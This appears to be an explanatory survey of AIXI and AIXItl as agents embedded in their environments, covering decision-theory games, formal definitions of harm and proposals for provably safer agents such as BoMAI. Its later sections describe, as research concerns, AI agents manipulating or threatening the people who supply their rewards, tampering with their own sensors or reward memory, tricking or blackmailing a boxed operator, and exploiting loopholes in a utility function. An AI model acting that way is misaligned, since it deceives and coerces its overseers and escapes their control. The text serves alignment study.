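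Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, did not believe there were problems that humans could solve easily but AIXI could not solve even in principle, though he said he had not thought very hard about AIXI or AIXItl. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one reader complained that Yudkowsky judged minds by selecting favourable games, since any feature that helps in one game can hurt in another. Another replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is hardly an arbitrary choice because it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

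### Would AIXItl really defect?

The size of the copy matters less than it first appears. The human can't finish simulating the copy before choosing either, because the copy would be running the same simulation. The human relies on symmetry instead, and AIXItl may be able to learn this symmetry if the game is repeated. The argument and figures in this section are derived from the definitions.

One very short environment program, the mirror program, sets the other player's action equal to AIXItl's. It misdescribes how the opponent works, but its predictions always match the actions of an exact copy. A candidate can run it in a few steps, and in it, cooperation yields 3 per round and defection yields 1.

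A problem arises if AIXItl begins by defecting. The copy then defects too, and a program in which the opponent always defects fits the history just as well as the mirror program. Suppose that these are the only two programs, with weights d and m, and that 100 rounds remain. AIXItl could cooperate once to see what happens, then continue cooperating if the opponent also cooperated and return to defecting otherwise. The weighted totals are

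```
cooperate once, then decide:    300·m  +   99·d
defect in every round:          100·m  +  100·d
```

The test is worthwhile if d is less than 200·m. So AIXItl keeps defecting only if the mirror program is at least 8 bits longer than its rival, assuming candidates can justify claims close to these totals. It then earns 1 per round and never discovers its mistake, just as it would under a dogmatic prior.

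Yudkowsky acknowledged that AIXItl might cooperate in simple games because of a false hypothesis. He expected it to do worse in more complex cooperative problems but had no proof. He argued more generally that a world with enough computing power to run AIXItl would contain other things too complex for it to model. A commenter on LessWrong replied that an approximation to AIXI can treat such things as partly random and still learn which of its models predicts best.

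### Why Theorem 14 is not contradicted

Theorem 14 compares the claims of two programs after the same history and under the same prior. In Yudkowsky's game, replacing the player also replaces the opponent, so the reasoner and AIXItl never face the same environment. The table, derived from the payoffs, shows all four combinations of player and opponent, assuming that the reasoner always cooperates and AIXItl always defects.

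| Player | Reward against the reasoner's copy | Reward against AIXItl's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 3 | 0 |
| AIXItl | 5 | 1 |

Each column is one fixed environment, and AIXItl earns more in both. Yudkowsky compares the 3 that the reasoner earns in the first column with the 1 that AIXItl earns in the second. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison, so his example doesn't refute it. The example does show that an agent could earn more than another in every fixed environment and still be a worse choice for someone who has to install the same program in both players.

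The diagonal environment also contains a copy of an agent, but it stays the same when a rival takes the agent's place. If environments could depend on the player's program in any way, no agent could be best, because a game could reward only programs whose code begins with a 0 (derived from the definitions). A theorem about embedded agents therefore has to restrict which games it covers. Yudkowsky's game at least applies the same rule to every player and rewards players only for what they do.

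Players that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they are not identical. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) construct programs that do this in a single round. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting its successor, but it also allows two FairBots to cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S has a proof, each program finds that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and S is true. This argument also works inside the formal system, which therefore proves "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, the system then proves S, so both programs cooperate.

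The cooperation that Barasz and colleagues obtain doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, and a defector cannot exploit it. A program on a real computer must limit the length of the proofs it considers, and the limit must be high enough to include the proof of S. AIXItl's proofs concern its candidates' claims rather than the opponent's behaviour.

### Games that reward more than actions

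In 2014 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described two games in which AIXItl fails because of how it computes. The first takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot contains a small computer that other robots can inspect. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega in the next cell carries cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of the cargo in its home cell when the game ends after five steps.

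Omega will exchange its cargo for Rob's only if it can see in advance that Rob will keep his side of the bargain. It can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks whether the first eight registers of Rob's computer contain a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo in the next step and do nothing else. To win, Rob moves next to Omega, rewrites his registers, drops his cargo, picks up Omega's and goes home.

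AIXItl controls only the output register, which determines what Rob does next, so it can't change the registers that contain its own program. Soares lets the game repeat so that AIXItl can learn the rules. A short program written for the game gets the $100 every time, but AIXItl never gets it, however large it is and however long it trains.

That short program could be one of AIXItl's candidates and even have the highest claimed value. The outcome would be the same, because AIXItl copies only the candidate's actions and Omega would still see AIXItl's own code in the registers (derived from the algorithm).

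In Soares's second game, HeatingUp, neither player needs to read code. Rob and Omega each receive 2 if both cooperate. If Omega defects, both receive 1 whatever Rob does. Rob can also exploit Omega, which gives him 3 and Omega 0, but he can find out how only through an intensive computation that warms his computer. A cautious Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. A simple program that always cooperates receives 2. AIXItl goes through a vast number of programs in every cycle, so it always heats the computer and receives 1.

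Soares concludes that, among embedded agents, AIXItl is not superior to every agent bounded by time t and length l. This is correct for his two games, since the winning programs are short and fast. He acknowledges that someone can always build a game to punish a particular agent, but argues that his first game doesn't single out AIXItl and that a sufficiently rational agent should win it. His result does not contradict Theorem 14, in which a program's registers and temperature have no effect on the environment.

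### Is the fault in AIXItl or in the robot?

One critic attributed the problem to the robot. Any machine that runs AIXItl needs a second component, which the critic called a router, to turn AIXItl's output into physical actions. If the router can't make the robot move to the right, for example, no program can, however intelligent it is. A router that let AIXItl write to the registers would remove this limitation, although the critic expected the robot to destroy itself while experimenting.

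The critic also argued that people would fail the same tests, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands by willpower or stop it from giving off heat. Another commenter disagreed, saying that a person could verifiably reduce their mental capacity by sitting in a bath of ice water or taking an anaesthetic. Soares replied that human failure is not a compelling reason to stop caring about the problem, and that an ideal agent should be able to win at HeatingUp.

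Soares had already considered connecting AIXItl's output to its own code. He objected that the resulting agent would no longer be AIXItl. After its first change to itself, it might run any program, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply.

To get around this, another reader proposed that AIXItl output a complete program for the robot in each cycle. The machine would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program until it finished, and reload the backup. The programs would be written in a language in which every program halts, and they could not access the backup. AIXItl would still receive an observation and choose an action in each cycle, but the action could be a program that rewrites Rob's registers and completes the trade.

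This arrangement could win the first game if the backup were somewhere Omega doesn't check. It might also help in HeatingUp, because AIXItl could do its computing before the round and then let a small program that produces little heat play the round. That works only if Omega measures the temperature during the round, not before it (derived from the rules). The reader conceded that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and that another agent might interfere with the backup.

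A further comment objected that the winning program's author knew the rules of the game, whereas AIXItl has to discover them. An agent that can rewrite itself but starts out ignorant would probably make itself useless before it learned how to do better. This weakens the games as evidence for any particular alternative to AIXItl, but they still count as counterexamples to the claim that AIXItl is superior to all bounded agents.

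Suppose that a cosmic ray is about to change the memory that stores AIXItl's program. According to Soares, AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to protect this memory, even if it had learned that the memory's contents match its own calculations, because it assumes that it will go on choosing actions as before whatever happens to the hardware. An environment program might simulate a laser cutting the wire between the robot's computer and its arm, but the next action would still arrive as an input from outside the simulation.

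Other participants thought that AIXI could learn from experience to protect its hardware, if damage to it usually led to lower rewards. Soares accepted that this might happen in some environments but not in all. One commenter observed that nobody had rigorously proved the popular claim that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head out of curiosity. AIXI's assumption that it will continue to act doesn't prove either that it will protect itself or that it will destroy itself. Later definitions also change the argument by treating the end of the agent's input as death.

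### Space-time embedded intelligence

A more direct solution is to abandon the separation between agent and environment in the definition itself. Orseau and Ring do this in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. The agent's program and memory at each moment are part of a world that runs them, limits their time and space, and can change them. In simplified notation, the best agent is

```
p*  =  argmax  V(p_1)
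       p_1 of at most l bits

V(p_1 ... p_t)  =   Σ    ρ(p_t+1 | p_1 ... p_t) · [ γ_t · u(p_1 ... p_t+1)  +  V(p_1 ... p_t+1) ]
                  p_t+1
```

Here p_t is the agent's entire program and memory at time t, and ρ is the probability law by which the world produces each p_t from the earlier ones. The utility function u measures how good the course of events is, and γ_t is the weight on utility at time t. The designer chooses only the first program, p_1, and the world produces everything else, including the agent's own thinking.

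The definition handles all the games above because it evaluates a program by the consequences of installing it (derived from the definition). In HeatingUp, a program that always cooperates scores 2 and AIXItl scores 1. If the world runs p_1 as both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates with its copy scores 3. A slow program misses opportunities while it computes, so the formula needs no separate time bound.

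This defines the best embedded agent but does not prove that any known agent comes close to it. The definition implies that some program of at most l bits has the highest score, and that it is an ordinary program the world can run. But finding that program requires knowing ρ, and if ρ is a universal prior, the scores are incomputable. The definition also does not determine how the chosen program reasons, or whether it still has a model of the world after changing itself.

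AIXI and AIXItl also assume a perfect record of everything that has happened, but an embedded agent's record is physical and the environment can alter it. Orseau and Ring (2012) prove in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some environments that can alter an agent's memory, only truly random behaviour is optimal.

Acting randomly can help an agent whose memory can be erased, as an example derived from the definitions shows. An agent has to go Left at the first junction and Right at the second, but the environment erases its memory in between and the junctions look identical. A deterministic agent takes the same action at both and always fails, while an agent that tosses a coin at each junction succeeds one time in four. If the agent has a perfect memory and the environment is known, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one.

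False memories would also affect AIXItl's claims. A proof of VA covers every possible history, including false ones, but a claim based on a false memory is valid for a history that never took place. It therefore doesn't bound what the program will earn in the real situation (derived from the definitions).

### Reflective oracles

AIXI has a more basic problem than AIXItl when it interacts with an agent as powerful as itself. Its prior contains only computable environments, and no computable environment can contain another AIXI. The theorems about learning require the true environment to have positive weight in the prior, which is sometimes called the "grain of truth" condition. This condition fails for both agents when two AIXIs play against each other. Enlarging the prior doesn't automatically help, because an agent that plans over the larger class may itself fall outside that class.

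One solution is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?", even if the program consults the same oracle. An ordinary oracle would lead to a contradiction, because a program could ask whether it will output 1 and then do the opposite.

The reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability lies exactly on the threshold. If it answers "yes" to the contrary program half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. With this exception, consistent answers provably exist for all programs at once.

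An agent with such an oracle can plan over a class of environments that includes other agents with the same oracle. Leike's thesis constructs a large, limit-computable class of this kind that contains a grain of truth. The thesis proves that agents using Thompson sampling over the class converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment with several agents. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

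Converging to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both players always defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, neither can gain by changing alone, and each receives 1 per round. If both cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, each receives 3. Given the game's payoffs, this is also an equilibrium when each round counts at least half as much as the one before. The theorem applies to both outcomes, so it solves the problem of modelling an equal but not Yudkowsky's problem of cooperating with one. The agents also remain separate from the environment and affect it only through their actions.

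No computer can implement a full reflective oracle, but a restricted version is computable. For a finite list of programs that all stop within a fixed time and query the oracle only about one another, consistent answers are solutions to a finite system of equations and inequalities. A computer can approximate a solution to any desired accuracy, though this may take far longer than running the programs (derived from the definitions). An agent using this restricted oracle could model equally powerful agents on the list, but it would lose the universality that AIXI was designed to have.

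### Agents that predict their own actions

Two works from 2025 make the agent part of what it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formalise the failures that critics attribute to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent, and try to prove that these failures occur. They concentrate on a variant of AIXI that applies the universal prior to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Programs in this variant produce both the actions and the observations, as a physical world containing the agent would, whereas environment programs in ordinary AIXI receive the actions from outside.

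This change creates another problem, as an example derived from the definitions shows. Suppose the agent has always gone Left and received 0.3 each time. A short program that outputs Left and 0.3 forever fits this history perfectly, but it contains no information about what would follow if the agent went Right. To evaluate Right, the agent can use only programs that reproduce this history and then output Right. Suppose a 30-bit program continues with Right and a reward of 0, and a 32-bit program continues with Right and a reward of 0.9. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent expects 0.18 from going Right. It therefore stays with Left, even if Right would really bring 0.9.

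The agent's experience with the action Left has given it very little evidence about the action Right. In ordinary AIXI, however, an environment program is a single rule for both actions, so rewards for Left can support a rule that also predicts the rewards for Right. Treating the agent's own action as another event makes the model more realistic, but it can remove some of the structure that would help the agent learn what its other actions lead to.

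Wyeth and Hutter study an incomputable agent that uses the universal prior. Their work therefore explains why the theory fails for idealised embedded agents, but it doesn't establish how AIXItl would perform in Soares's games. The simple argument from AIXItl's algorithm is enough to establish that.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents predict their own actions together with their observations, and are uncertain about themselves as well as the rest of the world. An agent that meets others running similar algorithms can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. The paper shows that this allows forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that regard themselves as separate from the environment. It also defines new kinds of equilibrium, because the usual definition holds the other players' strategies fixed when one player changes strategy.

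The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the difference (derived from the payoffs). Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected rewards are

```
cooperate:   3·s
defect:      1·s + 5·(1 − s)  =  5 − 4·s
```

Cooperation is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. If s is 90%, cooperation is worth 2.7 and defection 1.4. An agent that assumes the other player's choice is independent of its own always prefers to defect. Self-prediction gives the result Yudkowsky wanted without requiring the players to be exact copies, as long as the agent has learned that the two choices are closely related.

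The paper extends the theory to universal agents that start from Solomonoff's prior, and shows that they can form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions about each other's predictions. These agents are idealised and not computable, so the theorems give no result like Theorem 14, with explicit limits on time and length, for an agent that is part of its environment.

A learned correlation can also mislead an agent (derived from the definitions). Suppose two players have both cooperated on sunny days and defected on rainy ones in response to the weather. An agent that has not noticed the weather may conclude that the other player will match whatever it does. If it then cooperates on a rainy day, the other player still defects and the agent receives 0. The agent can correct this mistake only after acting on it, whereas in a game against an exact copy it could not correct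 it at all.

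## What would it mean to prove one agent safer than all bounded agents?

An agent that earns more reward than another is not necessarily safer. Hutter warns that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who hand them out, a problem he expects with any intelligence superior to humans. A theorem about safety therefore needs a measure other than reward. Let S(p) be a safety score between 0 and 1 for a program p, where 1 means no harm, and let p\* be the agent that someone has designed. The wanted theorem is

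```
S(p*)  ≥  S(p)     for every program p of at most l bits
                   that takes at most t steps per cycle
```

Like AIXItl, p\* may use more time than its rivals. The statement doesn't specify what counts as harm or how S combines different environments, and the theorem can be false, empty or useful depending on these choices. Arguments below without a named source are derived from the definitions.

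### Safer in every environment

The strongest version compares the agents in each environment q separately:

```
S(p*, q)  ≥  S(p, q)     for every bounded p and every q
```

No agent is safer than all bounded agents without further assumptions. The diagonal argument applies to harm as well as to reward and, as in HeavenHell, needs only a single choice. Suppose p\* goes Left in the first cycle, and in some environment Left causes an explosion while Right is harmless. A tiny program that always goes Right scores 1 there, and p\* scores 0. More computing time would not help p\*, because before its first action it has no evidence to distinguish this environment from one in which Right causes the explosion.

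Assumptions about the environments can exclude such cases. For example, we could assume that a particular action, Wait, never causes harm. An agent that waits in every cycle then scores 1, the maximum, in every environment. It therefore dominates all bounded agents, but it never does anything useful.

### The agent that does nothing

Some definitions of harm have the same effect without any assumption about the environment. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action:

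```
harm  =  expected value of  max(0, U_default − U_actual)
```

U_actual measures how well off a person is after the agent's action, and U_default measures how well off the same person would have been after the default action. Suppose half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 causes no harm, but treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 because one patient in ten dies from it who would otherwise have lived. A safety score based only on survival rates would be the same for both treatments.

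By this definition, an agent that always takes the default action causes no harm, because U_default and U_actual are equal. Richens and colleagues describe a bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated. The patient dies, but the bystander's harm is zero. If S counts only harm in this sense and the default is to do nothing, a program that does nothing gets a perfect score under any bounds, which makes the theorem true but trivial.

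Choosing another default only changes which program gets a perfect score. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, a doctor who withholds it does cause harm, but a program that prescribes treatment 1 to everyone then scores perfectly.

S could instead count all harm, including harm the agent failed to prevent. Doing nothing then scores badly in an environment where a fire spreads unless the agent opens a valve. But in another environment, opening the valve feeds the fire, so no agent can be safest in both unless it can tell them apart in time.

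Inactivity is also a problem in practical tests of AI systems. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, warns against counting systems as safe when they are merely inert at risky moments. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for ways to keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively. They must first define low impact, then ensure that the AI can still have enough impact to do useful work.

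The theorem therefore needs a floor on usefulness. If R(p) is a program's expected reward and r_0 is the floor, it becomes

```
R(p*) ≥ r_0   and   S(p*) ≥ S(p)     for every bounded p with R(p) ≥ r_0
```

Suppose there are three programs:

| Program | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Hasty | 0.70 | 0.9 |

A high floor can make a dangerous agent the winner. With a floor of 0.5, the careful program is the safest that qualifies. Raising the floor to 0.8 leaves only the hasty program, which wins with a safety score of 0.70.

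A penalty is an alternative to a floor. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from an action's utility. If λ is 2, the agent accepts 0.1 more harm whenever it gains more than 0.2 in utility. Armstrong and Levinstein also subtract a penalty, but cap the utility the AI can gain from its task and leave the penalty uncapped, so that the AI cannot justify a very large impact by doing its task extremely well.

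### Safer on average

A weaker theorem compares scores averaged over environments, with weights w(q) from the prior:

```
Σ  w(q) · S(p*, q)   ≥   Σ  w(q) · S(p, q)     for every bounded p
q                        q
```

Some policy always has the highest average, so this version is possible in principle. But a policy with a high average can still cause a disaster in some worlds. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant in one of two possible worlds, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. A fast process leaks nothing in the first world but blows up the plant in the second. A slow process leaks a little in both.

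| Process | World 1 (weight 0.9) | World 2 (weight 0.1) | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The agent with the fast process is safer on average, although it has a one in ten chance of causing an explosion and the other agent has none. This result depends partly on the scale of S. A leak is a loss of 0.15 here and an explosion is a loss of 1, so the explosion is less than seven times as bad as the leak. If it were more than ten times as bad, the agent with the slow process would be safer on average.

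Comparing worst cases would also favor the slow process, by 0.85 to 0. But if we consider all computable environments and S counts all harm, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the comparison can't distinguish them. Requiring that the probability of a disaster be at most 1% would exclude the fast process, but that result depends on the weights. If the second world had a weight of 0.005, the fast process would pass.

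The average is less misleading when the agent can discover which world it is in. If the agent could safely test a small batch first, a policy of doing so could score close to 1 in both worlds and would have the highest average. The danger comes from worlds that look alike until the agent has done something irreversible.

An agent can also be the safest in its class and still be dangerous. Suppose that working safely requires a 2-million-step check in each cycle, but t is 1 million. Every bounded program that meets the floor on usefulness must then skip the check, and perhaps none scores above 0.02 for safety. An agent that scores 0.03 would dominate them all. To show that an agent is safe, the theorem would also need an absolute guarantee, such as S(p\*) ≥ 0.99.

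### AIXItl with a safety score

AIXItl can be adapted to the average version by replacing reward with safety (the construction is derived from Hutter's). Let s be a score between 0 and 1 for a complete course of events up to the horizon. The value of a program p after a history h becomes

```
V_S(p, h)  =   Σ  2^-length(q) · s(events in q if p chooses the remaining actions)
               q
```

where q ranges over the environment programs that fit the history. Each candidate's claim now refers to V_S, as does the proof that the claim is never too high. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

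Theorem 14 carries over with the same computational requirements, because its proof doesn't depend on what the claims are about. The modified AIXItl's claimed safety is therefore at least as high as that of every program the theorem covers. As with reward, a higher claim does not guarantee a better result. For example, AIXItl might follow a program that opens a dangerous valve, then switch to another program before the first can close it.

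Claims also depend on how many environment programs a candidate can find. Suppose a program that does nothing has found environment programs with a combined weight of 0.04. If it scores 1 in all of them, it can claim 0.04. A riskier program has found a combined weight of 0.06 and scores 0.9 in each, so it can claim 0.054. AIXItl follows the riskier program because it can prove the higher claim. If another candidate used the better search and took no actions, it could claim 0.06, and AIXItl would follow it instead.

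The score can include a minimum requirement for usefulness. If s is 0 whenever the task is unfinished at the horizon, doing nothing no longer gets the best score. But AIXItl would then prefer finishing the task with a safety score of 0.1 to stopping. If an unfinished task scores 0.9 instead, and stopping is harmless, AIXItl has a reason to try only when it expects an average score above 0.9. In choosing the score for an unfinished task, the designer again has to decide how much risk the task is worth.

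### What the construction requires

A program must be able to calculate the score, or at least approach it from below, from the history or the environment program. This excludes a score that is 1 only if the agent never does harm, however long it runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checkable set of rules can approve exactly the programs that never perform a forbidden action, because a finite record cannot show what a program will never do. A finite horizon avoids this difficulty, but harm after the last cycle then has no effect on the score. With a ten-year horizon, a poison that takes eleven years to act leaves the score at 1.

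Scores must not be negative, for the same reason as rewards. A scale from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, but environment programs that stop responding add nothing to V_S, so on this scale AIXItl treats a possible end of the interaction as a total disaster.

A designer might prefer to count a peaceful end as safe, but Wyeth and Hutter show why this is difficult. They extend AIXI to general utility functions and prove that values can be approached from below if the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and itself approachable from below, and if a history that ends early scores no more than its worst possible continuation. If an early end scored 1 and some continuation scored 0, a candidate would have to prove that an environment program will never respond again, and for many programs no such proof exists. A safe shutdown is easier to represent as an environment that continues without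 further influence from the agent.

The candidates must also have short enough proofs. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. His rules are more demanding than a lower bound on average safety, so the result does not apply directly to AIXItl, but one of his examples shows how hard it can be to prove a program safe. The program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Whether it is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted.

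Finally, the prior has to be acceptable, because a dogmatic prior that predicts harm after any departure from a chosen policy could keep AIXItl from ever discovering a safer policy.

### A score about the world instead of the camera

A score calculated from the history can cover only what the agent observes. Suppose a robot carries boxes past a vase, and the score is 1 unless its camera shows a broken vase, in which case it is 0. If the robot walks slowly, it breaks the vase 5% of the time. If it covers the camera and runs, it breaks the vase half the time, but the camera never shows this. Walking therefore scores 0.95 on average, and running scores 1.

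Alex Mennen addressed this problem for AIXI in a 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. He argued that AIXI, given the chance, would tamper with its input so that it observed only good things. Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist tampering with its reward, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. Under Hutter's argument, AIXI has no reason to resist tampering that does not threaten its survival.

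An earlier proposal, by a writer called Anja, applied a utility function to the whole record of actions and observations. Such a function can penalise covering the camera. Mennen objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in a rule against tampering, so the rule would have to be perfect.

His own solution starts from the fact that the environment program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. He moves the rewards in AIXI's formula inside the sum over environment programs, which does not change the result, and then replaces them with a utility function U that takes the program itself as an input:

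```
AIXI:       Σ  2^-length(q) · (r_k + ... + r_m)
            q

Mennen:     Σ  2^-length(q) · U(q, a_1 ... a_m)
            q
```

In both sums, q ranges over the programs that produce the observations in question. U can run q and check whether the vase breaks, whatever the camera shows. Walking then still scores 0.95, but running scores only 0.5.

The modified AIXItl can use such a score if the score is computable and never negative. A candidate that has found an environment program q can calculate U for q and include the result in its claim. U can also measure harm as Richens and colleagues define it, by running q once with the agent's actions and once with the default actions. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions cannot make this comparison directly, because they depend only on the history, which contains only the first run.

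Mennen assumes that U is bounded. For agents with infinite lifetimes, he adds a continuity condition, which rules out endless postponement, as when Hutter's agent never takes a holiday. AIXItl has a finite horizon, so it does not need this condition.

An agent cannot learn about some harms. Two environment programs may return the same observations whatever the agent does, even though people suffer in only one of them. The agent's experience can never be evidence for one program over the other, so the programs' lengths permanently determine how much the suffering counts.

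### Why the score is hard to write down

In Mennen's proposal, U has to determine everything that happens in an environment program and rate how desirable it is. This is most of the problem, because one program may simulate the world atom by atom while another calculates only what the camera will show. U would have to identify a vase or a person in every such program without any labels.

Even a complete description of causes and effects would not determine what counts as harm. Richens and colleagues discuss two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Intuitively, she harms him in the first case, but some philosophers argue that she does not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theft requires a measure of Alice's direct effect on Bob,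 while the shooting requires one that includes the torture she prevented. Anyone defining S with a single formula would have to choose between these measures.

The choice of default raises similar disputes. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) considers whether someone harms Robin by not giving him golf clubs. The answer depends on whether Robin was entitled to expect them. The paper gives no general recipe for choosing the default, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about it, as in cases of euthanasia.

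Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid judging harm by measuring an AI's impact. They compare the world in which someone turned the AI on with the world in which its start signal failed. The comparison might use billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values of these variables.

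This approach still requires a judgment about which changes matter. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the apricots it serves help sway a vote that decides a very close election. The effect is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count it as high impact, because many other small events could have had the same result. They therefore look at changes that someone could have predicted in advance.

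Mistakes in the score are likely. According to *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), the first version of a utility function is likely to have loopholes that allow an agent to cause harm, and people may not survive the discovery of one. A dominance theorem does not protect against this. Suppose S overlooks groundwater. A plan that pumps waste into the ground scores 1, although its true safety is 0.4, while another plan scores 0.97, which is its true safety. An agent that reliably maximises S will choose the first plan, and a more thorough search makes the agent more likely to find such a plan.

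### Has anyone proved such a theorem?

There appears to be no published theorem that one agent is at least as safe as every agent within limits t and l. The closest result seems to be in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). It proves guarantees of both usefulness and safety for a single agent, as the version with a floor requires, but compares the agent with a set of trusted mentors, who are people or AI policies that can take over when necessary.

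Ebtekar and Cohen use mentors because, they write, an agent in fully general environments cannot guarantee safety without some form of external guidance. In the first example above, a mentor who knew that Left causes the explosion could save p\* from it, but no increase in t or l could.

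## What safety theorems exist for universal agents?

Before Ebtekar and Cohen gave a universal agent a mentor, two agents from 2019 and 2020 already learned from a person or a trusted policy. Their designers proved results about both reward and safety. A third design lets people change the agent's goals. Researchers have also warned about agents that seek their own death, explore until something destroys them, or get around a rule meant to keep them close to human behaviour.

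### An agent that plans one episode at a time

A reward-maximising agent with enough power might take control of whatever supplies its rewards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the motive for doing so. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), acts in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in the observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining cycles bring a reward of 0. Anything the operator does outside at BoMAI's suggestion therefore comes too late to change that episode's rewards.

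At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable environment program and follows the best policy for it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. If the prior gives positive weight to the true environment and to the mentor's policy, then in the limit BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's.

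The proof relies on a limit to how much information BoMAI can gain. The mentor's chance of taking over an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain if the mentor does so. An episode's overall expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of that chance. Because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, these squares have a finite sum, so the chance shrinks to zero. BoMAI's predictions about the mentor's policy and its own then become accurate, and it follows the policy with the higher predicted reward. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far outperform people, for example by proposing new cancer research, but the theorem guarantees only the mentor's level of performance.

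The safety result is harder, because BoMAI has to learn that outside power is useless to it. Suppose that in one environment program the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number in the computer's memory some time later. The two programs make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second program, BoMAI would benefit from tricking the operator into starting a process that changes the memory after the door opens. Experience without tampering cannot rule out the second program, so the prior has to make it unlikely.

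BoMAI's prior therefore penalises memory, whereas a speed prior penalises time. An environment program has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and each extra cell multiplies its weight by a factor β below 1. A program in which the current rewards depend on events after the door opens has to calculate those events within the ℓ cells before it outputs the rewards. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends needs no cells for this. If the first program needs 20 more cells than the second and they are otherwise equal, β = 1/2 gives it about a millionth of the second's weight (derived from the definitions).

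Cohen and colleagues call an environment program benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused in the same episode. They assume that every sufficiently accurate non-benign program needs more cells than the true environment program. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually relies only on benign programs approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The program BoMAI relies on becomes accurate with experience, and a small β makes it unlikely to need more cells than the true one, so by the assumption it is probably benign.

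The assumption about memory is unproven. Cohen and colleagues cite a public leaderboard of learning agents, on which the better agents used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support, because the agents were a few programs written by people, and the assumption covers every accurate program.

Lowering β also raises the theorem's bound on how often BoMAI needs its mentor, because the bound is inversely proportional to the true environment's weight. If the true program needs 1,000 cells, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the bound by a factor of roughly 2^1000. A small β makes BoMAI safer in the limit, but it may therefore also greatly prolong the period before the limit, for which there is no theorem. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate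 plans.

BoMAI also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because operators could ask for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode and improve their judgement over time. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

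Like AIXI, BoMAI is not computable if its prior covers all programs, because some programs never respond (derived from the definitions). Its designers call it "wildly intractable".

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) changes how the agent plans instead of using a sealed room. The agent ranks environment programs by current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total, where β sets how pessimistic the agent is. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these programs.

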